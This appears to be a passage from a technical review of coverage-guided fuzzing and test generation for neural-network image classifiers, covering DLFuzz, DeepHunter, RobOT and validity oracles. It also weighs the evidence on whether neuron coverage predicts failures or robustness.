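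These are some of the best results for coverage guidance, and the budgets in the second and third experiments were equal. But Odena and Goodfellow don't say whether random search ever mutated its own mutants. If it always started from the original images, it had little chance of finding the NaNs. A carelessly written loss calculation typically produces NaNs when a class score becomes so small that the computer rounds it to 0, which may take many accumulated changes.

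Setting L to 0 in TensorFuzz would easily provide the missing control, because the fuzzer would then keep practically every mutant regardless of coverage. Odena and Goodfellow argue that such a fuzzer would get no useful guidance, since almost any input would count as new. They may be right, but they report no run that tests this.

### DLFuzz and its single rival

DLFuzz changes an image to maximise:

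obj = Σ cᵢ − c + λ · Σ nⱼ

Here c is the score of the class the network gave the original image, the cᵢ are the scores of the next most likely classes, and the nⱼ are the outputs of the neurons to be activated. The default is four of these next most likely classes and ten neurons. The first part pushes the image towards a wrong answer, much as an adversarial attack does. λ sets the weight of coverage.

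Guo, Jiang and colleagues compared DLFuzz with DeepXplore on three MNIST and three ImageNet networks, starting from 20 images for each. DLFuzz generated 366 failing inputs in total, about three per starting image. They checked all 366 by eye and found that none of the changes had altered what the image showed. On average, DLFuzz found 339% more failing inputs than DeepXplore, made 90% smaller changes, and reached 2.9% higher neuron coverage.

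The comparison is somewhat biased towards DLFuzz. On LeNet-1, DeepXplore found 20 failing inputs and DLFuzz found 47. DeepXplore moves on to the next seed after its first success, so it can find at most 20 in one pass through 20 images. DLFuzz can generate several variants of the same image, which may all expose the same weakness. DeepXplore's limit explains less of the difference on VGG-16, where it found 13 failing inputs and DLFuzz found 89.

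The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of coverage, because the two tools differ in their objective, oracle and permitted changes. A run with λ set to 0 that kept mutants regardless of coverage would isolate it, but Guo, Jiang and colleagues don't report one.

They did compare four rules for choosing which neurons to activate:

- those that earlier tests covered often;
- those that earlier tests covered rarely;
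- those with the largest weights;
- those whose output is close to the threshold.

All four rules for choosing neurons reached similar coverage. The first, which favours neurons that are already covered, did slightly better than the rest. This is odd, because activating those neurons again can't raise neuron coverage directly. Since opposite rules work about equally well, the choice of neurons probably has little influence, and the gains probably come from another part of the search.

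Other evidence on gradient-based search is consistent with this. DeepXplore found fewer disagreements between models when it used its coverage term. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2022) write in *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* that Harel-Canada and colleagues also found fewer test inputs when they took neuron coverage into account.

### DeepHunter with and without coverage

DeepHunter can run without coverage guidance. In *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, Xie, Chen and colleagues used this option in an experiment on LeNet-4, with 500 correctly classified MNIST images as seeds. Each configuration ran for 2,000 iterations of about 0.24 seconds, or roughly eight minutes in total.

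| Coverage signal | Rule for choosing seeds | Failing inputs |
|---|---|---|
| NC | Favour the least mutated | 2,096 |
| TKNC | Favour the least mutated | 2,032 |
| SNAC | Favour the least mutated | 1,858 |
| NBC | Favour the least mutated | 1,743 |
| KMNC | Favour the least mutated | 1,124 |
| NC | All equally likely | 2,030 |
| NC | TensorFuzz's rule | 680 |
| NC | DeepTest's rule | 677 |
| None | Unguided mode | 390 |

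Xie, Chen and colleagues conclude that coverage-guided testing is generally more effective than random testing. Taken at face value, the figures support this conclusion. Every guided configuration found more failures than the unguided one, and the best found more than five times as many.

However, coverage feedback seems too rare to explain the fivefold increase in failures for neuron coverage. LeNet-4 has only 148 neurons, and a mutant can join the queue only if it activates a neuron for the first time. At most 148 mutants can therefore join the 500 original images, so the originals always make up at least three-quarters of the queue. Probably far fewer mutants join, because the 500 original digits already activate many of the neurons.

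The unguided mode may also differ from the others in other ways, such as how it chooses seeds or what it does with passing mutants, but Xie, Chen and colleagues don't describe either. Keeping all the mutants could fill the queue with near-copies, while keeping none would prevent changes from accumulating.

With the coverage signal held fixed, switching from DeepTest's seed selection rule to choosing evenly among all seeds tripled the number of failures, from 677 to 2,030. DeepTest and TensorFuzz both favour the newest seeds, so once neuron coverage stops rising, they probably apply most of their mutations to a handful of images. Choosing evenly spreads the mutations over hundreds of different digits, some of which are much easier to mutate into failures.

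KMNC, the finest criterion, gave the worst guidance. Testing guided by KMNC found 1,124 failures, little more than half as many as testing guided by NC, the criterion DeepGauge was supposed to improve on. Xie, Chen and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the unguided mode reached higher KMNC coverage than either of the KMNC-guided rules that favour new seeds.

### Solving for a test

Concolic testing can switch on ReLU neurons that are fully off, which gradient search can't. The name combines "concrete" and "symbolic". The tester runs a concrete input, records its path through the program, and uses a solver to find how the input must change to take a different path. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) applied this to networks by treating the pattern of active and inactive neurons as the path.

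For example, the picture with a = 0.9 and b = 0.2 leaves h₂ off in the two-pixel classifier, because b − a is −0.7. To turn h₂ on, the solver must find a picture in which b − a is positive, say at least 0.01. If it minimises the largest change to any pixel, it lowers a and raises b by 0.355 each, which gives a = 0.545 and b = 0.555.

For a neuron in a deeper layer, the solver also has to fix which earlier ReLUs are on, as in the MC/DC experiments. It then searches only among inputs that share that pattern, and may need another starting input if none of them works.

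Odena and Goodfellow consider concolic testing complementary to their own approach. They note that simple fuzzers have been very successful on ordinary software even though more sophisticated techniques exist. A fuzzer can run a large batch of mutants through a network at once on a graphics processor, whereas a solver handles one target at a time and would need hours to work through all the MC/DC pairs of even a small network. A fuzzer can try an enormous number of inputs in that time, so concolic testing makes most sense for a few specific neurons that random mutation has failed to reach.

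### Guiding the search by loss

In *RobOT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues use loss instead of coverage to find tests that make a network more robust when developers add them to its training data. They argue that an altered image with a higher loss is a stronger adversarial example, so retraining on it should improve robustness more.

Some seeds reach a high loss much more easily than others, so comparing raw losses between seeds can be misleading. Wang and colleagues therefore ask whether the loss could still rise within the allowed distance ε of the seed. Their measure, first-order loss (FOL), uses the gradient of the loss to estimate how much it could still rise. A value of 0 means that the search has gone as far as it can. If the limit applies to L2 distance (the ordinary straight-line distance between two images), they give the formula as:

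FOL(x) = ε · ‖∇ₓJ‖₂

This L2 formula seems to be wrong, because it leaves out how far x has already moved from the seed. Suppose the input is a single number, the seed is 0, ε is 0.1 and the loss rises with a slope of 2. At x = 0.1, the search has reached its limit, so the measure should be 0, but the formula gives 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Wang and colleagues also give a version for a limit on the largest change to any pixel, which subtracts the distance already covered and gives 0. The two limits are identical for a single number, so the two formulas should agree. The L2 formula in effect measures only how steep the loss is at x.

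The generator, FOL-Fuzz, closely resembles DLFuzz. Both push an image away from its original class, but FOL-Fuzz's objective uses FOL instead of neuron outputs. It keeps a mutant if FOL reaches a new high or falls almost to 0, because Wang and colleagues want a mixture of weak and strong adversarial examples.

FOL-Fuzz and ADAPT were given the same amount of time to generate tests, and the network was retrained separately on each tool's tests. The table shows the retrained networks' accuracy on 20,000 adversarial images, half from FGSM and half from PGD, when each tool had 20 minutes.

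| Dataset | Failing inputs, FOL-Fuzz | Failing inputs, ADAPT | Robustness gain, FOL-Fuzz | Robustness gain, ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7,226 | 8,943 | 68.0% | 54.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 18,527 | 21,872 | 69.0% | 27.2% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 24,864 | 33,692 | 40.0% | 34.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,050 | 6,947 | 27.4% | 20.5% |

ADAPT found more failing inputs on every dataset, but those found by FOL-Fuzz were more useful for retraining. FOL-Fuzz was also ahead on all four datasets after 5 and 10 minutes. After 20 minutes, its average lead was 17 percentage points across the four datasets, but about 9 points when Fashion-MNIST is excluded.

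The test favours FOL-Fuzz, because FGSM and PGD also work by raising the loss, and networks tend to become robust to the kind of image they are retrained on. In another experiment in the same paper, networks retrained on FGSM and PGD images were 19–26% less robust to the outputs of DeepXplore, DLFuzz and ADAPT than to further FGSM and PGD images. Wang and colleagues didn't test the networks retrained with FOL-Fuzz on ADAPT's images, which would have been a harder test.

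They didn't run either tool without its guidance, so the comparison can't show whether coverage helps ADAPT. They also compared the coverage-guided tools with plain adversarial attacks, by retraining on a selection of each method's outputs. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, the attacks often improved robustness more than DeepXplore, DLFuzz or ADAPT did. DLFuzz gave the smallest average improvement of the three tools, 31%, compared with 48% for DeepXplore and 53% for ADAPT, even though it had generated several times as many failing inputs as DeepXplore in its developers' experiments.

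### Later guides

DeepSensor, a tool by Jin and colleagues, also aims to activate neurons but changes which ones count. It adds a little noise to ordinary inputs and measures how much each neuron contributes to the resulting rise in loss. To do this, it uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the participants. For each neuron, it averages the difference the neuron makes when added to different groups of other neurons, with the remaining neurons set to 0.

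Suppose noise raises the loss by 0.9 when two neurons are working, by 0.5 with only the first, by 0.1 with only the second, and by 0 with neither. The first neuron adds 0.5 on its own and 0.8 when the second is already working, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.65. The second adds 0.1 on its own and 0.4 when the first is already working, so its value is 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first neuron is "excitable", in Jin and colleagues' term. The calculation doubles in size with every extra neuron, so larger networks need an approximation.

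DeepSensor searches for inputs that activate as many "excitable" neurons as possible, which it selects by their effect on the loss. Jin and colleagues report that it found about 1.2 times as many errors caused by adversarial inputs as earlier tools did, and about five times as many caused by polluted training data. Because of how it selects neurons, these results are better evidence for loss as a guide than for coverage.

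More recent generators do not all use the same signal to guide their search. *Fuzzing the brain* (2025) combines neuron coverage with other signals. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) concentrates on the mutation step, with a fuzzer that processes inputs in batches and adapts the size of its changes. In DeepHunter's results, the choice of which inputs to mutate had a greater effect than the choice of coverage criterion, which suggests that the mutation step is a sensible place to look for improvements.

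## When a generated input counts as a failure

A generated input counts as a failure only if it is valid for the task, its correct label is known, and the classifier's output differs from that label. If a fuzzer distorts a handwritten 3 until the classifier outputs 8, most of the tools in the previous section would save the image as a failing input even if it doesn't meet these conditions.

The fuzzer has found a mistake only if people still read the distorted image as a 3. The distortion may have closed the two gaps on the left of the 3, so that people now read an 8 and the classifier is correct. Or the distortion may have smeared the strokes until people can't make out any digit, in which case the image has no correct label.

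In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) define a valid input as one that a person who knows the task can confidently assign to one of its classes. A valid input need not be realistic, since a digitally altered dog can look very strange and still be recognisable as a dog. Ordinary software often checks whether its inputs are valid, as when a square-root function rejects a negative number. A classifier of animal photographs has no such check, so it will label a picture of a car as an animal.

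### How each oracle can go wrong

A metamorphic test assumes that the alteration preserved the label. If it didn't, the test can go wrong in both directions:

| What people see | Classifier's answer | Metamorphic verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | Failure | Failure |
| 8 | 8 | Failure | Pass |
| 8 | 3 | Pass | Failure |
| No digit | 8 | Failure | None, because no answer is right |

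Smaller changes make these errors rarer, provided the tool limits the total change and not just each step, but they also test less. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) argues that noise and occlusion reveal little about how a classifier responds when meaningful features vary, because they usually leave an image's meaning intact.

Differential testing doesn't assume that the changed image keeps its original label, so it allows larger changes. But a disagreement doesn't show which network is wrong, and it is meaningless if the image doesn't show a digit. Pei and colleagues used a majority vote to label images for retraining, but the majority can be wrong. If two of three networks classify an image as an 8 when people see a 3, the image is labelled 8, and retraining teaches the third network the same mistake.

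Differential testing also misses any mistake that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues think this rarely matters, because developers mostly build and train their networks independently. Given their accuracies, the three LeNets in their experiments would all fail on about one test image in 400,000 if their mistakes were independent. But all three learned from the same 60,000 images, so they probably share many more mistakes. If many of the 3s in those images had been labelled 8, all three networks could have learned the same error.

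Human labels avoid these problems but take a lot of work. Riccio and Tonella needed 220 people to judge 1,080 images, with two people per image. The DeepXplore runs on digits, photographs and driving frames produced 15,325 disagreements, so checking them in the same way would take more than 30,000 judgements. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) proposes reducing this work by training a classifier on human verdicts on pairs of images, then asking a person to judge only the pairs the classifier can't decide.

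### Judging validity with a generative model

In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) automated the check with a variational autoencoder (VAE). In a VAE, one network compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers, called a latent vector, and a second network reconstructs the image from it. A VAE trained on digits reconstructs digits well and most other images badly.

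Their VAE gives a mean and a spread for each pixel, from which they calculate how probable the original image is. An image counts as invalid if this probability falls below a threshold. For MNIST, they chose the threshold that best separated digits from pictures of clothing. For the house numbers in SVHN, they used CIFAR-10 images as the invalid examples.

This method can be very sensitive to changes that hardly affect a human reader. Suppose the VAE models a background pixel as a normal distribution with a mean of 0 (black) and a standard deviation of 0.1. A faint grey of 0.1 lowers that pixel's probability density to 61% of its peak. If 500 background pixels have the same tint, the density of the whole image falls by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁹, although a person could still read the digit.

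Dola and colleagues tested DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic (a concolic testing tool) on four MNIST networks and four SVHN networks. On average, the VAE classified 42% of the generated images as invalid, but the rate varied enormously:

- It rejected every image from DeepConcolic.
- For DLFuzz, it rejected 36–46% of the images on three MNIST networks, less than 1% on the fourth, and 9–20% on the SVHN networks.
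- For DeepXplore on MNIST, it rejected over 90% of the images with a rectangle over part of the digit, but less than 1% of those with small dark patches. With the lighting rule, the rate was 94% on LeNet-1 and below 1% on LeNet-4.

The rate also depends on the validator. When Dola and colleagues replaced the VAE with PixelCNN++, another generative model, the new validator rejected every image that DLFuzz generated for the MNIST networks.

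Images that the VAE rejected often raised coverage. On LeNet-1, the first 100 valid images from DeepXplore activated 36 of the 52 neurons, and adding the first 100 invalid ones raised the count to 42. If the VAE identifies invalid images correctly, a generator guided by neuron coverage may therefore favour distorted images.

### Asking people

Riccio and Tonella checked both the generators and the validators against human judgement. They tested five generators:

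- DeepXplore, adapted to look for mistakes by a single network, and DLFuzz, which both alter pixels;
- Sinvad and Feature Perturbations, which alter the numbers inside a generative model;
- DeepJanus, which converts a digit into a line drawing and moves the drawing's control points.

Each tool produced 100 misclassified images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, and every tool except DeepJanus also produced 20 for ImageNet. The MNIST and SVHN images were all meant to show a 5, and the ImageNet images were all meant to show a pizza. Two crowd workers examined each image and either chose a class or said that it showed none.

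Riccio and Tonella report validity and label preservation separately, and leave out images whose validity the two workers disagreed about. Combining their figures gives the number of confirmed failures, meaning images that both workers considered valid and that kept their label:

| Tool | MNIST, out of 100 | SVHN, out of 100 | ImageNet, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 69 | 41 | 17 |
| DLFuzz | 98 | 35 | 19 |
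| Sinvad | 56 | 6 | 5 |
| Feature Perturbations | 50 | 28 | 20 |
| DeepJanus | 89 | 4 | – |

Only 114 of the 500 failures reported on SVHN were genuine, meaning that both workers considered the image valid and it had kept its label. Both workers considered another 182 images valid, but these hadn't kept their label. The workers disagreed about the validity of 134 more, and both considered the remaining 70 invalid. When the workers agreed about a Sinvad image, they considered it valid 90% of the time, but only 9% of those valid images had kept their label. Sinvad had mostly turned 5s into realistic images of other digits.

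The SVHN counts may understate how often the tools preserve labels. The photographs are small and often include parts of neighbouring digits, and Riccio and Tonella don't report how people labelled the unaltered originals. DLFuzz makes very slight changes, yet only half of its valid SVHN images kept their label, so people may have misread some of the originals too. The results also cover only one class per dataset.

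The validators did much worse than the overall figures suggest. Riccio and Tonella tested the VAE method of Dola and colleagues alongside SelfOracle, a similar tool that needs no invalid examples to set its threshold. On average, the two validators matched human judgement 78% of the time, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match, but a validator that accepted every image would have scored 88% because people considered most of them valid.

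Of DeepXplore's MNIST images, the VAE method rejected 65 of the 75 that people considered valid and accepted all 18 that they considered invalid. DeepXplore's lighting rule had turned some digits almost completely black or white, and nearly uniform images may be easy for a VAE to reconstruct. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including several from Sinvad in which people saw no real object.

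The 42% from Dola and colleagues is therefore a poor estimate of the share of images people would find unreadable. It measures the share that one particular model classified as unlike the training data.

### Generators that imitate the training data

Dola and colleagues also built validity into the search itself. They added the VAE's probability p(x) to DeepXplore's objective, with a weight λ:

obj(x) = obj_DeepXplore(x) + λ · p(x)

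Starting from 200 seeds per dataset, this version produced 5.6 times as many valid images as the original on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN. The average time per valid image fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. But the same VAE guided the search and determined which images counted as valid, so the experiment doesn't show that people would find more of the images valid. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes a later framework that adds a measure of perceptual quality to the generative model.

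Other generators search among latent vectors and turn each one into a new image, which can differ from the original in style or pose. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, compared a VAE, a generative adversarial network (GAN) and Stable Diffusion for this purpose. In a GAN, a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, learns to turn random noise into an image step by step, guided by a text prompt.

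All three used the same search, which doesn't use neuron coverage. It creates 25 variants of a seed's latent vector, keeps the 10 closest to a misclassification, and combines and mutates them to make the next 25. To measure closeness, it subtracts the highest score of any other class from the score of the expected class. If the expected class is 3 with a score of 0.6, and the next highest is 8 with 0.3, the difference is 0.3. The search stops when the difference becomes negative or after 250 rounds.

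Maryam and colleagues ran it on five tasks, with 100 seeds for each model, and had two people judge every misclassified image. The table shows confirmed failures out of all reported failures for the larger of two mutation sizes.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| SVHN | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
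| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

Stable Diffusion produced the most confirmed failures on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the fewest on both digit datasets. On CIFAR-10 it preserved 37 labels and the GAN preserved 5, a ratio of about seven. (Maryam and colleagues write that it preserved up to 32 times as many, but 32 is the difference between the counts.) Stable Diffusion took about a second to generate one MNIST digit, while the VAE took about a quarter of a millisecond.

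Even with Stable Diffusion, most reported failures were unconfirmed on three of the five tasks. This is partly because of the search objective, since turning a 3 into a genuine 8 lowers the classifier's score for "3" just as well as fooling the classifier does. A more accurate classifier makes fewer real mistakes, so the search is more likely to end with an image that is unreadable or whose true label has changed. Consistent with this, Riccio and Tonella found in earlier work that misclassified images were more often invalid when the generator had targeted a better classifier.

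Smaller mutations can help. On SVHN, Stable Diffusion produced 15 confirmed failures out of 66 with mutations a tenth as large. Tying the image more closely to the prompt might help too. Maryam and colleagues used a guidance setting of 3.5 to create seeds but only 1.4 to mutate them. They say the lower setting keeps mutated images true to their labels, but they also say that lowering it loosens the connection to the prompt.

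The expected labels are also less certain than in earlier tools. A VAE seed comes from a labelled test image, whereas the GAN and Stable Diffusion create seeds from a requested class. The only check that those seeds showed the requested class was the output of the classifier under test, so some may have been mislabelled before the search began.

Evaluators also need to decide how to treat ambiguous images. Riccio and Tonella excluded 24–32% of each tool's SVHN images because the two workers disagreed about validity, although such images hardly meet their own requirement of a confident label. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) lets evaluators answer "unsure" and reports the share of these images as a separate ambiguity score, which is more informative than excluding them.

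### Unusual inputs with a right answer

Discarding every generated input that looks unlike the training data could remove some of the most important tests. Pei and colleagues point to a crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to recognise a white trailer against a bright sky, a case that Tesla's tests had not included. A validator trained on ordinary road scenes might have rejected that image, even though it would have been a fair test because the trailer was plainly an obstacle.

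DeepJanus is a less extreme example. Its black-and-white house numbers look nothing like the photographs in SVHN, and the two validators accepted at most 1% of them. But the workers judged 61% of the images they agreed on to be valid.

Security testing has an even stronger reason to include unusual inputs, because an attacker can choose them deliberately. If faint noise makes a classifier label a 3 as an 8, that is a failure even if no camera would produce the noise. Riccio and Tonella therefore consider pixel-altering tools more relevant to security than to ordinary functional testing.

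An almost black image gives the classifier no basis for choosing one digit over another. Counting it as a misread 3 would inflate the failure total, and adding it to the training data as a 3 would train the network on a false label.

Such an image can still be a fair test of a larger system. Dola and colleagues suggest putting a detector in front of the classifier to return an error for inputs unlike the training data. Testers would then judge the classifier only on inputs that belong to its task, and test the detector on a much wider range. The detector would fail if it let the black image through or rejected a readable 3. The results for DeepXplore's digits suggest that a VAE-based detector could make both mistakes often.

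## Whether higher coverage means better tests

The case for coverage-guided testing of neural networks comes from ordinary software testing. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. A network's neurons correspond to separate rules that it has learned.
2. Tests that activate more neurons therefore explore more of the network's behaviour.
3. Tests that explore more behaviour reveal more failures.
4. So testers should choose tests that raise coverage as far as possible.

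The finer criteria count sections of a neuron's range, or pairs of neurons, instead of active neurons, but the argument for them has the same form.

### Do neurons correspond to rules?

Pei and colleagues argue that each neuron tends to detect one feature by itself. One problem is that two networks can behave identically while their neurons give different outputs. In the two-pixel classifier, h₁ is ReLU(a − b), and the output layer multiplies it by 3. Multiplying the weights going into h₁ by 10 and cutting the outgoing weight from 3 to 0.3 makes h₁'s outputs ten times as large but leaves the classifier's scores for every picture unchanged. The dim picture with a = 0.45 and b = 0.40 now gives h₁ an output of 0.5 instead of 0.05, so it covers h₁ at a threshold of 0.25 and coverage rises.

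The DeepGauge criteria that use each neuron's training range avoid this problem, because that range grows by the same factor. But like neuron coverage, they still depend on how many neurons compute the same value. If two copies replace h₂, each with half its outgoing weight, the classifier behaves exactly as before. Yet at a threshold of 0, the neuron coverage of the picture with a = 0.9 and b = 0.2 falls from two neurons out of three to two out of four.

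A defender of coverage can fairly reply that line coverage is useful despite having the same weakness. Copying a block of code changes the percentage without changing what the program does. On this view, the first premise doesn't have to be strictly true, as long as different kinds of input tend to activate different neurons. There is some evidence that they do, since pairs of MNIST images activated more neurons in LeNet-5 when they showed different digits than when they showed the same one.

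### Does coverage measure how much behaviour the tests explored?

Coverage also depends on the network and the activation threshold, not just on the tests. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, measured coverage on ten image classifiers with 5 to 54 layers. Of the three ResNets, which were tested on CIFAR-10 images, the deepest had the highest neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.45, at 98.0%. At 0.75 it had the lowest, at 58.9%, compared with 75.4% for the shallowest. Depending on the threshold, a rule such as "keep testing until coverage reaches 90%" would therefore be easy to satisfy on one network and perhaps impossible on another.

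Programs can also compute the same coverage criterion differently. For LeNet-1, Li and colleagues report that top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) fell from 96% to 29% as k rose from 5 to 35. Under DeepGauge's definition, coverage can't fall as k rises, because a neuron among the 5 most active in its layer is also among the 35 most active. From k = 15 onwards, their figures equal 10/k, so their program apparently divides by k.

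Testers arguably only need coverage to compare test sets on one network with fixed settings, and experiments on language models, described below, support this use. On image classifiers, however, noisy copies of a few photographs scored higher on many criteria than a varied set of real photographs. Coverage can therefore rise even when the tests explore little that a user would care about.

### Does exploring more behaviour reveal more failures?

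The third premise is the hardest to defend. It is reasonable for ordinary software, where untested lines can contain bugs, but a network has no such lines. A failing input can also produce neuron outputs that correctly classified inputs have already covered, as the dim picture does. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier research that found adversarial examples throughout the regions that coverage criteria define. If failures are that widespread, a tester can find one without reaching a new region.

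Coverage doesn't guarantee that tests will find failures in ordinary software either. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) note in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* that researchers have questioned whether code coverage is a strong indicator of effective tests. But if no test has run a line of code, the tester at least knows that any bug in that line is still hidden. An uncovered section of a neuron's range gives no such assurance, because it may contain no failures and perhaps no valid input ever reaches it.

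Whether higher coverage brings more failures is therefore a question for experiments. These experiments address several claims that are easy to confuse:

- Retraining on tests with higher coverage makes a network more robust, meaning that small changes to an input are less likely to fool it.
- Test sets with higher coverage contain more failing inputs.
- The failures in those test sets have more varied causes.

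A thousand slight variants of one image of a 7 that the network misclassifies would support the second claim but not the third. Training on them might not make the network much more robust either.

### The effect of test-set size

Larger test sets tend to have higher coverage and contain more failures, so coverage and the number of failures can rise together even when they are otherwise unrelated. Suppose each test has a 1% chance of covering any given item. After *n* tests, the expected coverage is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Suppose also that 5% of tests fail, that five equally common faults cause these failures, and that the items a test covers don't affect whether it fails.

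| Tests | Expected coverage | Expected failures | Expected number of faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 5 | 3.2 |
| 200 | 87% | 10 | 4.3 |
| 400 | 98% | 20 | 4.9 |

Coverage has no bearing on how many failures or faults are found in this example, yet someone comparing these three test sets would conclude that higher coverage leads to finding more of both. Retraining experiments have the same problem, because 400 extra training images will usually change a network more than 100 will.

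Test set size can have a large effect on coverage. Li and colleagues found that sign-sign coverage on LeNet-5 rose from 1.9% with 100 MNIST images to 11.9% with 6,400.

In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) ran the control missing from DeepGauge's experiment. On ResNet-20, 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images gave a k-multisection coverage (KMNC) of 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images made with CW raised it to 63.8%. Adding the other 5,000 ordinary test images instead raised it to 64.5%.

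When a person must label each test, coverage should be judged by whether it leads to better tests for the same number of labels, which means comparing test sets of equal size. This comparison leaves out one way coverage is meant to help, since a tester who follows it keeps adding tests until it stops rising and so ends up with a larger test set. But testers can also enlarge a test set without recording neuron outputs.

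### Comparing test sets of equal size

Chen and colleagues then tested seven criteria on nine networks. Six of the networks classify images, two predict steering angles and one recognises spoken words. They altered each network's inputs in one to four ways, which gave 29 combinations of network and alteration. They used adversarial attacks on the image and speech classifiers, and patches or lighting changes on the driving frames.

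For each combination, they built 500 test sets of 1,000 inputs, mixing ordinary and altered inputs in random proportions. The share of altered inputs ranged from almost none to almost all. They calculated the Spearman correlation between a set's coverage and this share, which is 1 if ranking the sets by coverage and by share gives the same order, and −1 if it gives opposite orders. Results were similar for sets of 100 and 500 inputs.

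The table counts the correlations that were at least moderate, which Chen and colleagues define as 0.4 or more in either direction.

| Criterion | Combinations | 0.4 or above | −0.4 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (NC) | 29 | 0 | 2 |
| TKNC | 29 | 2 | 8 |
| KMNC | 29 | 1 | 7 |
| Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) | 29 | 3 | 1 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) | 29 | 5 | 1 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 29 | 13 | 0 |
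| Distance-based surprise coverage | 25 | 5 | 5 |

For the five criteria that count neurons or sections of their ranges, these correlations were more often negative than positive. On one driving network, the correlation for TKNC was −0.98, so the sets with the highest coverage had the fewest altered frames. Perhaps the altered frames all affected the network in similar ways, which would make a set full of them less varied.

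SNAC did best of these five, but mostly when the changes to the images were large. On ResNet-20, its correlation was 0.72 for FGSM images and only 0.14 for CW images. Chen and colleagues explain that FGSM doesn't try to keep its changes small, so its images push more neurons outside their training range.

Likelihood-based surprise coverage gave the best positive result with size held fixed. Its correlations were at least moderate for every kind of alteration on five of the nine networks, and reached 0.99 on both driving networks. They were close to zero or negative on the three networks for CIFAR-100 (a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10) and ImageNet. Surprise compares each input with training data from its predicted class, and these three networks predicted the right class only 65–71% of the time.

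The correlation also depended on the upper bound for surprise, which testers have no good way to choose. Kim, Feldt and Yoo included this bound to exclude irrelevant inputs, but Chen and colleagues, on their advice, set it to the highest surprise value found, which excludes nothing. When Chen and colleagues lowered the bound to exclude the most surprising tenth of inputs, the correlations on ResNet-20 fell from between 0.54 and 0.71 to between −0.83 and −0.86. On LeNet-5 they fell from about 0.91 to between −0.23 and 0.08. The lowered bound probably excludes many altered inputs, which then can't fill any buckets. A tester who used the bound as intended could therefore get the opposite ranking.

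Chen and colleagues also repeated the analysis using the share of failing inputs instead of the share of altered inputs. The results barely changed, because most altered inputs fail. For the same reason, these mixed sets can't show whether a criterion responds to failures or just to alterations.

Test sets made up only of ordinary inputs avoid that ambiguity. In these sets, the highest correlation between any criterion and the share of failing inputs was only 0.20, and about three-quarters of the correlations were not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that ordinary inputs contain too few failures for a clear result. This could be true of LeNet-5, which is right 98.7% of the time, but it is less plausible for VGG-19, which is right on only 64.7% of ImageNet images, so a random set of 1,000 contains about 350 failures.

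The more likely reason is that random sets are too similar to one another. The number of failures in a random VGG-19 set has a standard deviation of only about 15, or 1.5% of the set, whereas the share of altered inputs in the mixed sets could be anything from 0 to 100%. The experiment therefore shows that coverage is almost useless for choosing between random samples, but not whether it could distinguish ordinary test sets that differ more.

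### Coverage and robustness

Dong and colleagues studied 100 networks to see whether coverage correlates with robustness. They trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10, attacked each with FGSM, JSMA and CW, and retrained it separately on the images from each attack, which produced another 75 networks. One of their measures of robustness was the CLEVER score, which estimates the smallest change to an input that would change the network's answer, so a higher score means a more robust network.

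Across networks, neuron coverage had a Kendall correlation of between −0.16 and −0.29 with the CLEVER robustness score. Ignoring ties, this means that the network with higher coverage was also more robust in only 36–42% of pairs of networks, where chance would give 50%. SNAC was the only criterion with a positive correlation, which was weak and appeared only on CIFAR-10.

This is weaker evidence against coverage than it looks. Dong and colleagues used the same test images for every network trained on a given dataset, so test-set size can't explain the result. But they were comparing networks, whereas a tester usually has one network and wants to compare test sets. Coverage differs between architectures for many reasons, as the ResNet figures from Li and colleagues illustrate, and a network could have low coverage because many of its neurons are rarely active.

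Dong and colleagues also tested whether the change in coverage from adding adversarial images to the test set correlated with the change in robustness after retraining. They found no correlation for any criterion except TKNC, which correlated negatively on CIFAR-10. This is a more direct test of the claim about retraining, but the number of added images varied because they kept only the successful attacks. JSMA's success rate on MNIST, for example, ranged from 25% on the VGG networks to 89% on the LeNets. The increase in coverage therefore depended partly on how easy each network was to fool before retraining.

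Yang and colleagues tested retraining more directly, in a replication of a study by Yan and colleagues. They used DeepHunter to alter training images from four datasets and kept the ones that the network misclassified and that raised coverage. They added these images to the training data in stages and retrained the network on each enlarged set. None of their measures of the network's quality improved steadily as coverage rose.

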